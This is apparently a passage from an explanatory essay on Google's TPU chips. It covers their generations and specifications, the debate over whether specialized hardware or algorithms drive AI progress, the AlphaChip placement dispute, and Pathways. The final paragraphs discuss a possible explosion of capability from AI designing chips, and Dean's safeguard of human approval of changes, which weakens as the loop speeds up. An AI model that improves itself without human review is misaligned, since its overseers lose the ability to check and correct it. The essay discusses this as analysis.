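A bfloat16 multiplier therefore needs one-ninth as many adders as a 32-bit multiplier and about half as many as a standard 16-bit one. The rule applies only to this part of the circuit, so a whole chip shrinks by less.

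Bfloat16 began in DistBelief as a way to send less data between machines. According to Jouppi, the main reason for building it into the hardware was compatibility, since researchers could train a model on CPUs, GPUs or TPUs and get the same results.

### From TPU v2 to Ironwood

In their 2026 retrospective, Jouppi and colleagues compared the five generations of training chips:

| Chip | Year | Peak bfloat16 speed per chip (trillion operations per second) | HBM per chip (gigabytes) | HBM speed (gigabytes per second) | Links per chip | Chips per pod |
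|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 | 2017 | 46 | 16 | 700 | 4 | 256 |
| TPU v3 | 2018 | 123 | 32 | 900 | 4 | 1,024 |
| TPU v4 | 2021 | 275 | 32 | 1,200 | 6 | 4,096 |
| TPU v5p | 2023 | 459 | 96 | 2,765 | 6 | 8,960 |
| Ironwood | 2025 | 2,307 | 192 | 7,300 | 6 | 9,216 |

The basic design stayed the same. Each chip has two large cores built around systolic arrays, and the compiler decides when data moves in and out of on-chip memory, which in a CPU is handled by caches. But the designers of v2 shrank the arrays from 256 × 256 to 128 × 128, because small matrices leave much of a large array idle, and Ironwood returned to 256 × 256.

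Google's figure of a 100-fold gain in speed per chip compares bfloat16 on v2 with an 8-bit format on Ironwood. In bfloat16 alone, the gain is 50-fold. A pod's peak speed grew 3,600-fold when measured across the same two formats. Memory speed, the bottleneck of the first TPU, is still a bottleneck because it rose only about tenfold. Ironwood has to do about 316 operations for each byte it reads from HBM to stay busy, compared with 66 for v2.

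In pods of thousands of chips, as with DistBelief, some machine is usually failing. An Ironwood pod has 2,304 host computers, one for every four chips. If each host worked 99.9 percent of the time, all of them would be working at once only about 10 percent of the time. To work around failures, Google has since v4 joined its racks with optical circuit switches, which use tiny movable mirrors to steer light from one fiber to another. Each rack holds a cube of 64 chips, and the switches can connect any set of cubes into a torus. When a cube fails, the operators can replace it with a spare without moving any cables. Ironwood's 144 cubes are enough for four jobs of 2,048 chips each, with 16 cubes left over. New racks can also start work as soon as they arrive, whereas a v3 pod was unusable until engineers had installed and tested all 1,024 chips.

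### The 2026 split

In April 2026, Google announced its eighth generation as two separately designed chips, TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference (Vahdat, *Our eighth generation TPUs*). Google's reason, according to Quartz (2026), was that the needs of training and inference were diverging as more customers ran AI agents. Among earlier generations, the first did only inference, the fourth paired a training chip with an inference chip, TPU v4 lite, and the sixth, Trillium, focused on inference. Quartz wrongly reported that every earlier generation had used a single chip for both jobs.

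Two more TPU systems, TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max, followed on November 9. Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, counted four new TPU systems in a year. TPU 8i Max puts two chips in one package for models that process very long texts, and TPU 8tx is for inference on confidential data.

TPU 8i triples the on-chip memory from Ironwood's 128 megabytes to 384, but a simulation suggests that this helps only in narrow circumstances. *Coco* (Kushnir, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that Google's chip architects use to analyze simulated designs. In the system's comparison, published in October 2026, the extra memory helped mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their parts (the "experts") for each input. It did so only if the model had fewer than 64 experts and had to answer in under two seconds. In those cases the chip could load the experts' weights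 ahead of time and avoid waiting for HBM. The paper does not give the size of the gain, and measurements on real chips could differ.

TPU 8i also replaces the torus with a network called Boardfly. Mixture-of-experts models send data between chips that may be far apart, and on a torus that data has to pass through many other chips. Boardfly directly connects every chip on a board of four, then every board in a group of eight, and then 36 groups into a pod. In the simulation, this moved the bottleneck from the network to the computation.

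### Predicting what models will need

The designers of a chip that suits only some models have to predict which models people will run. Dean told Latent Space that a new design might take two years to reach a data center and then has to stay useful for three to five more, so designers are trying to predict what computations people will want two to six years ahead. He said co-design helps because researchers tell the architects what seems about to work and the architects tell them what will be possible. If a feature takes up little space on the chip, the team may include it as a bet, since it could make some future operation ten times faster and wastes little space if nobody uses it. A large change calls for careful experiments first and usually has to wait for the chip after next. Researchers also shape models to fit the chips they will have.

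The forecasts have sometimes been wrong. In 2014 some at Google expected applications to use batches big enough to run TPU v1 at its peak, and the engineers sized its buffer for up to 2,048 inputs. But developers cared more about quick answers, and one team cut its response-time limit from 10 milliseconds to 7 while moving its application to the chip.

The TPU's greatest success, running the Transformers behind today's language models, was largely unforeseen. TPU v2 was in service before Google researchers published that network design, but by 2026 Transformers made up 74 percent of the work on Google's training TPUs. They run well on the old design because, like earlier neural networks, they consist mostly of matrix multiplications. The SparseCores also turned out to be useful for helping chips exchange data while the main cores compute.

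More specialized chips are less likely to benefit from this kind of luck. Kushnir and colleagues wrote that each generation requires committing billions of dollars years before deployment, and that a new chip's projected advantage over its predecessor can shift by tens of percent when the architects update their assumptions each quarter.

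## The 2019 paper and the claim that specialized hardware drives AI progress

The 2019 paper that recounts the speech-recognition estimate was written by Dean to accompany a keynote at a chip designers' conference. In it, he made a case for specialized chips that went well beyond the TPU, arguing that further progress in AI would need hardware built for neural networks.

Dean began with what neural networks had achieved once computers were fast enough to train large ones. His main example was ImageNet, a contest in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per photograph. The winning error rate fell from 26 percent in 2011, before any neural network had won, to 2.3 percent in 2017. A person who has practiced for about 20 hours gets just over 5 percent wrong.

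Processors stopped getting much faster at about the time they became fast enough for deep learning. Dean cited a projection that the performance of general-purpose CPUs would double every 20 years, or grow about 3.5 percent a year. He compared this with a 2018 OpenAI analysis in which the computation used for landmark AI results doubled every 3.43 months, or grew more than 11-fold a year. At those rates, a CPU would become 1.2 times as fast in five years, while the computation used for a landmark result would grow about 180,000-fold.

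Later estimates of demand are lower. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate by Sevilla and Roldán of the research group Epoch AI that the computation used to train notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, it doubles every 5.9 months and grows about 1,160-fold in five years. The two figures don't prove that growth slowed, because OpenAI had picked out a few famous results and Epoch AI used a broader set of models.

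Even the lower rate is much faster than the rate at which CPUs improved. But this gap shows only that the extra computation had to come from something other than faster CPUs, such as buying more machines. Dean prefers specialized chips because neural networks have features that make such chips efficient, above all their tolerance of low precision.

### Two readings of the claim

The strong reading of the claim that specialized hardware drives AI progress is that better chips cause better models, so a laboratory with better chips should end up with more capable AI. A weaker reading is that chips make larger models affordable, and capability depends on what researchers do with the computation. The 2019 paper presents specialized hardware as a way to increase the scale of models and datasets, which is consistent with both readings. It includes no experiment that separates the effect of chips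 from that of better methods.

Dean's later remarks fall in between. In February 2025, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, he said that hardware and scale partly drive improvement between model generations, but that better algorithms, model designs and training data matter equally "and perhaps even more so." He said much the same about Gemini, Google's family of large AI models, in Sequoia Capital's *LIVE* (2025). A year later he told Latent Space that he expected more specialized hardware to bring "much more capable models for affordable prices." That is closer to the strong reading, though it is also a prediction about price.

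The two readings have also moved closer together, because models can now give better answers by computing for longer. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the Transformer who led Gemini with Dean, put the cost of one arithmetic operation at about 10⁻¹⁸ dollars. At that rate, a model that does a trillion operations for each token (a word or piece of a word) produces about a million tokens per dollar. If a new chip cut the cost per operation tenfold, the same dollar would buy ten times as much reasoning. Dean said Google's experiments showed better answers with ten times the computation, though he wanted a larger improvement. Cheaper arithmetic can therefore make models more capable, but only with algorithms that use it well.

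### What Google's own figures show

The 3,600-fold growth in the peak speed of a TPU pod between 2017 and 2025 looks like strong evidence for Dean's view. The figures from Jouppi and colleagues allow two ways of breaking it down:

3,600 ≈ 36 (more chips) × 50 (faster chips at equal precision) × 2 (8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers)

3,600 ≈ 123 (more power) × 29.3 (more speed per watt)

The first breakdown shows that a good part of the growth came from connecting more chips, and the second shows that most of it came from using more electricity. Most of the gain in pod efficiency came with Ironwood, which raised the total from 5.2-fold at TPU v5p to 29.3-fold. At equal precision, the total is only about 15-fold. These figures compare peak speed with rated power, so they don't measure efficiency in real training jobs.

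Neither breakdown isolates the effect of specialization, because TPU v2 was already a specialized chip. Between v2 and Ironwood, Google also gained from finer manufacturing and faster memory, which help other chips too. Jouppi and colleagues mention the "accelerator wall", other researchers' argument that after the first couple of generations, most of a specialized chip's gains come from Moore's law. They reply that TPUs have overcome this limit, citing the 3,600-fold growth. That is weak evidence, because the figure includes gains from more chips and more power, and they do not separate better design from better manufacturing. The 2017 comparison of the first TPU with a CPU of its day is more direct evidence about specialization, despite its flaws.

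The pods did not keep up with demand on their own either. Their 3,600-fold growth in eight years works out to about 2.8-fold a year, while demand growing 4.1-fold a year would have increased about 80,000-fold. Developers can make up the difference by training for longer or on more machines. Google, for example, trained Gemini 2.5 on several v5p pods in more than one data center.

Rivals such as OpenAI reached the frontier largely on Nvidia's GPUs, so TPUs in particular were not necessary. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) reports that GPUs still bring in roughly 80 percent of the revenue from AI accelerators and remain the main chips used for training. Having TPUs was not sufficient either, because before Gemini Google's problem was how it used its chips. Dean told Latent Space about the one-page memo that led to Gemini, in which he had written that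 Google was "being stupid" by splitting its computing power and its best people among separate projects on large models.

This counts against the strong version of the claim for TPUs, but much less for specialized hardware in general. Nvidia's GPUs have become steadily more specialized for neural networks, and Jouppi and colleagues note that most AI accelerators now have systolic arrays and high-bandwidth memory. No lab has trained a frontier model on ordinary CPUs for comparison.

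### Hardware and algorithms

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated how much of the progress came from computation of any kind and how much from better methods, using results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a formula in which a model's error falls as its size and training data grow, and each year of research has the same effect as increasing both. They found that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months (with a plausible range of 5 to 14), much faster than Moore's law. Even so, they concluded that the growth in computation contributed more to the overall improvement than the algorithms did.

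Their estimate implies that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient over the period. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of this gain by removing modern refinements from a small Transformer one at a time and measuring how much more computation it needed. Most refinements improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested improved it only 7.9-fold at small scale. These included the switch to the Transformer from the LSTM, an older network that reads text one word after another.

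The answer seems to be that the most important improvement grows with scale. To reach a modest level of performance, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the Transformer, and to reach a better one it needed 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the amounts of computation in use in 2023 and got

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

The factor of 352 comes from the switch to the Transformer, the 3.7 from a better balance between model size and training data, and the 2.6 from everything else. Their total, before rounding, is 3,360. The first two factors depend on scale and account for 88 percent of the total gain, measured logarithmically.

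It is a long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and a small error in the LSTM's trend would change the 352 a lot. The total also falls short of the earlier estimate by a factor of 6.5, which better data or untested innovations might explain. But the general finding has persuaded others. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts it and gives a deliberately extreme illustration, in which capability C depends on the quality of algorithms A and training computation T:

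C = min(A, T) × T

If A is 10 and T is 5, then C is 25. Doubling T raises C to 100, but doubling A leaves it at 25, because in this model better algorithms add nothing beyond what the available computation can exploit.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, there is no clear answer to whether hardware or algorithms mattered more, because much of the algorithmic gain would not have appeared without the computation. This fits Dean's middle position fairly well. But the evidence concerns the amount of computation, which a company could get from TPUs, GPUs or any other hardware it could afford. The economics paper also raises the possibility that researchers found methods that work best at large scale because they were working at ever larger scale.

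A recent statement from Google provides similar evidence, with the same limitation. In October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computation and organizational investment, but did not say how much each contributed.

### The hardware lottery

Specialized chips may also steer research. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued that an idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, even if another idea is better. Neural networks lost out to other methods for decades, until researchers found that GPUs could run them. As the industry specializes its chips further, it becomes more expensive to try ideas that don't fit them.

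The usual reply is that TPUs ran the Transformer well, though their designers had not foreseen it. Transformers made up 21 percent of Google's production workload within 15 months of the paper that introduced them, and 74 percent of the training TPUs' work in 2026. Jouppi and colleagues cite this in answer to skeptics who had expected such a chip to go out of date quickly.

It answers those skeptics well but not Hooker, who would expect an idea that suits the chips to spread. Over the same period, recurrent networks such as the LSTM fell to less than 0.5 percent of Google's work. We can't tell from these figures whether they declined because they were worse or because they process text in sequence, which leaves a large grid of multipliers partly idle. Shazeer acknowledged that "the algorithms are following the hardware." Moving data had come to take more time and energy than arithmetic, which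 favors matrix multiplication because multiplying two N × N matrices takes about N³ operations on only N² numbers. When Patel asked what AI would look like if the reverse were true, Dean answered that there would be many more lookups into very large memories.

Hardware has continued to shape the Transformer through a series of changes that Patel and Singh call "a hardware-driven trajectory." As a model writes, it stores intermediate results for every earlier token and has to read them all back for each new one. In the original design, each of the model's "attention heads" keeps its own set of results. Many newer models instead have several heads share a set, which reduces memory traffic but slightly lowers quality. By Patel and Singh's figures, sharing cuts the storage for a text of about 4,000 tokens from 2.1 gigabytes in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to about 0.5 gigabytes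 in a slightly larger version of Llama 3.

The hardware lottery can also favor one accelerator over another. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel, who founded that chip research firm, argues that the Chinese company DeepSeek shaped the experts in its model to fit Nvidia's Hopper chips, and that TPUs struggle to run the model as a result. He is optimistic, concluding that the largest gains come from designing models, software and chips together. Hooker worries about the same dependence of models on particular hardware.

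### AlphaChip and the dispute over it

Dean also predicted in the 2019 paper that machine learning would help design the chips. He thought a program could learn to lay out a chip the way AlphaGo had learned to play Go, and he reported "preliminary-but-promising" results. The system later became known as AlphaChip.

Its creators, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, describe its origins in Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*. Engineers divide a TPU into dozens of blocks, and a single block can have millions of components to place and connect. AlphaChip concentrates on the macros, which are large components such as memories. It places them one at a time, a conventional program fills in the small logic cells around them, and the system then scores the finished layout:

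reward = −(wire length + λ × congestion + γ × density)

Here λ and γ set how much crowded wiring and crowded components affect the score. The program uses reinforcement learning to adjust its neural network so that it earns higher scores. It can also train on older blocks before working on a new one.

The first version of the score rewarded layouts for minimizing a rough measure of wire length that academics commonly report. Goldie recalled that the TPU engineers were "kind of angry" to be shown results they had no use for, because they cared about power, area, timing and the length of the routed wires. The two teams then worked out quick approximations of these measures and checked them with commercial software. Some of the resulting layouts were curved or donut-shaped, which shortened the wires but was more complicated than human designers would have wanted to attempt.

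Google published the method in *Nature* in 2021 and said it produced layouts at least as good as human experts' in under six hours. Other chip design researchers doubted this. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, rebuilt missing parts of the system and tested it on public designs. It often did worse than commercial software and simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes and gradually stops keeping those that make the layout worse. Igor Markov (2023), in *The False Dawn*, wrote that Google had withheld most of the inputs needed to reproduce the *Nature* results.

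Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (November 2024) that Cheng's team had not pre-trained AlphaChip on earlier blocks, had used far less computing power, had stopped training too early and had chosen test designs unlike modern chips. The first objection is the most serious, since learning from earlier blocks is supposed to be AlphaChip's main advantage. But the TPU blocks are proprietary, so outsiders can't repeat Google's test, and the public evidence is not enough to tell whether AlphaChip beats the best alternatives.

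The later evidence is mainly about use. Goldie and Mirhoseini say that Google has used AlphaChip in four generations of TPU, for a growing share of the chip's area. AlphaChip's layout was used only if the engineer or team accountable for mistakes in that block chose it over their own. This is meaningful evidence that the layouts were good enough to manufacture. But it comes from two people who now run Ricursive Intelligence, a company that sells the idea of AI-designed chips, and it doesn't show how a rival method would have done on the same blocks.

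Dean predicted, more boldly, that automating the whole process might cut the time needed to design a complex chip from many months to weeks. In February 2025, he said the design stage still took 12 to 18 months and 150 people.

### Sparse models and Pathways

In the paper, Dean also forecast a single model that could perform thousands or millions of tasks, using only a small part of itself for each one. Its components would differ in structure, and some would search for better structures for themselves. The model would use much less computation on easy examples than on hard ones, and it would learn a new task from a few examples by reusing what it had already learned.

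Dean based this on a 2017 mixture-of-experts model by Shazeer and others, which used two or three of its 2,048 experts for each input. In his 2019 paper, he wrote that the model was about 9 times more efficient to train on a translation task. By 2025 he was describing the gain from that early work as 10 to 100 times, without explaining the higher figure.

In 2018 Google had started building Pathways, software that could run such a model. It lets a researcher write one Python program that treats thousands of chips as a single machine. Google used it to train its largest Gemini models on tens of thousands of chips. Pathways can also handle components that need different amounts of computation and update at different times, but in February 2025 Dean said Gemini was "not making use of some of its capabilities yet."

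Gemini matches part of the sketch. One model handles text, images, sound and code, and does many tasks without being trained for each one. Gemini 1.5 Pro also uses a mixture of experts. But Dean complained in 2025 that the experts in current models were all the same size and that their paths merged again too quickly. He wanted some paths to use 100 or 1,000 times as much computation as others, and he wanted teams to be able to improve one part, say for Southeast Asian languages, without retraining the rest. Models now use more computation on hard problems, but largely by reasoning for longer rather than by choosing a more computationally intensive path.

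Dean said the delay happened because the existing approach worked so well that it was hard to justify changing it. He was right about the general-purpose model and about sparsity, but the irregular, self-organizing structure remained a research idea.

### The loop between AI and chip design

Together, these two forecasts raise the possibility that AI designs better chips, which then train better AI. In the February 2025 interview, Dean hoped that a few people with an automated search could replace the 150 who design a chip. Google could then plan for models six to nine months away instead of guessing two or more years ahead, and could justify specializing its chips further.

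Manufacturing limits how fast the hardware loop can run. Dean said the most advanced chips take three to five months to make, and that the time is getting longer because they have more layers of metal wiring. Patel pointed out that a training run takes about as long, so the two could overlap. New algorithms can also run on existing chips, so they don't have to wait for new ones. But if progress resembles the formula from the economics paper, a shortage of computation will eventually limit the gains from better algorithms, and the pace of progress will depend on the slower hardware loop.

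Patel asked whether all this could produce an explosion of capability, and Shazeer answered, "Quite possibly." Dean agreed. He said models at the time could split a problem into about ten steps and get the whole thing right perhaps 80 percent of the time, and he hoped for 90 percent on problems of 100 to 1,000 steps. If errors at each step are independent, the failure rate per step would have to fall from about 2.2 percent to between 0.1 and 0.01 percent, roughly a 20- to 200-fold reduction. He expected substantial improvement to continue for the next few generations.

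Dean also expected people to misuse such models for misinformation and automated hacking, and he called safety an engineering problem, comparing it to writing software for aircraft. Patel objected that nobody leaves a Boeing 737 alone with a lot of computers for a couple of years and gets back version 1000. Dean proposed keeping a person in charge of the loop. The system could explore research ideas, but people would decide which changes went into the main code. Shazeer added that models could check one another's output, since recognizing a problem is easier than producing good work. Dean conceded that none of this would be easy. His safeguard also depends on reviewers understanding each change before they approve it, and they would have less time to do so as the loop got faster.
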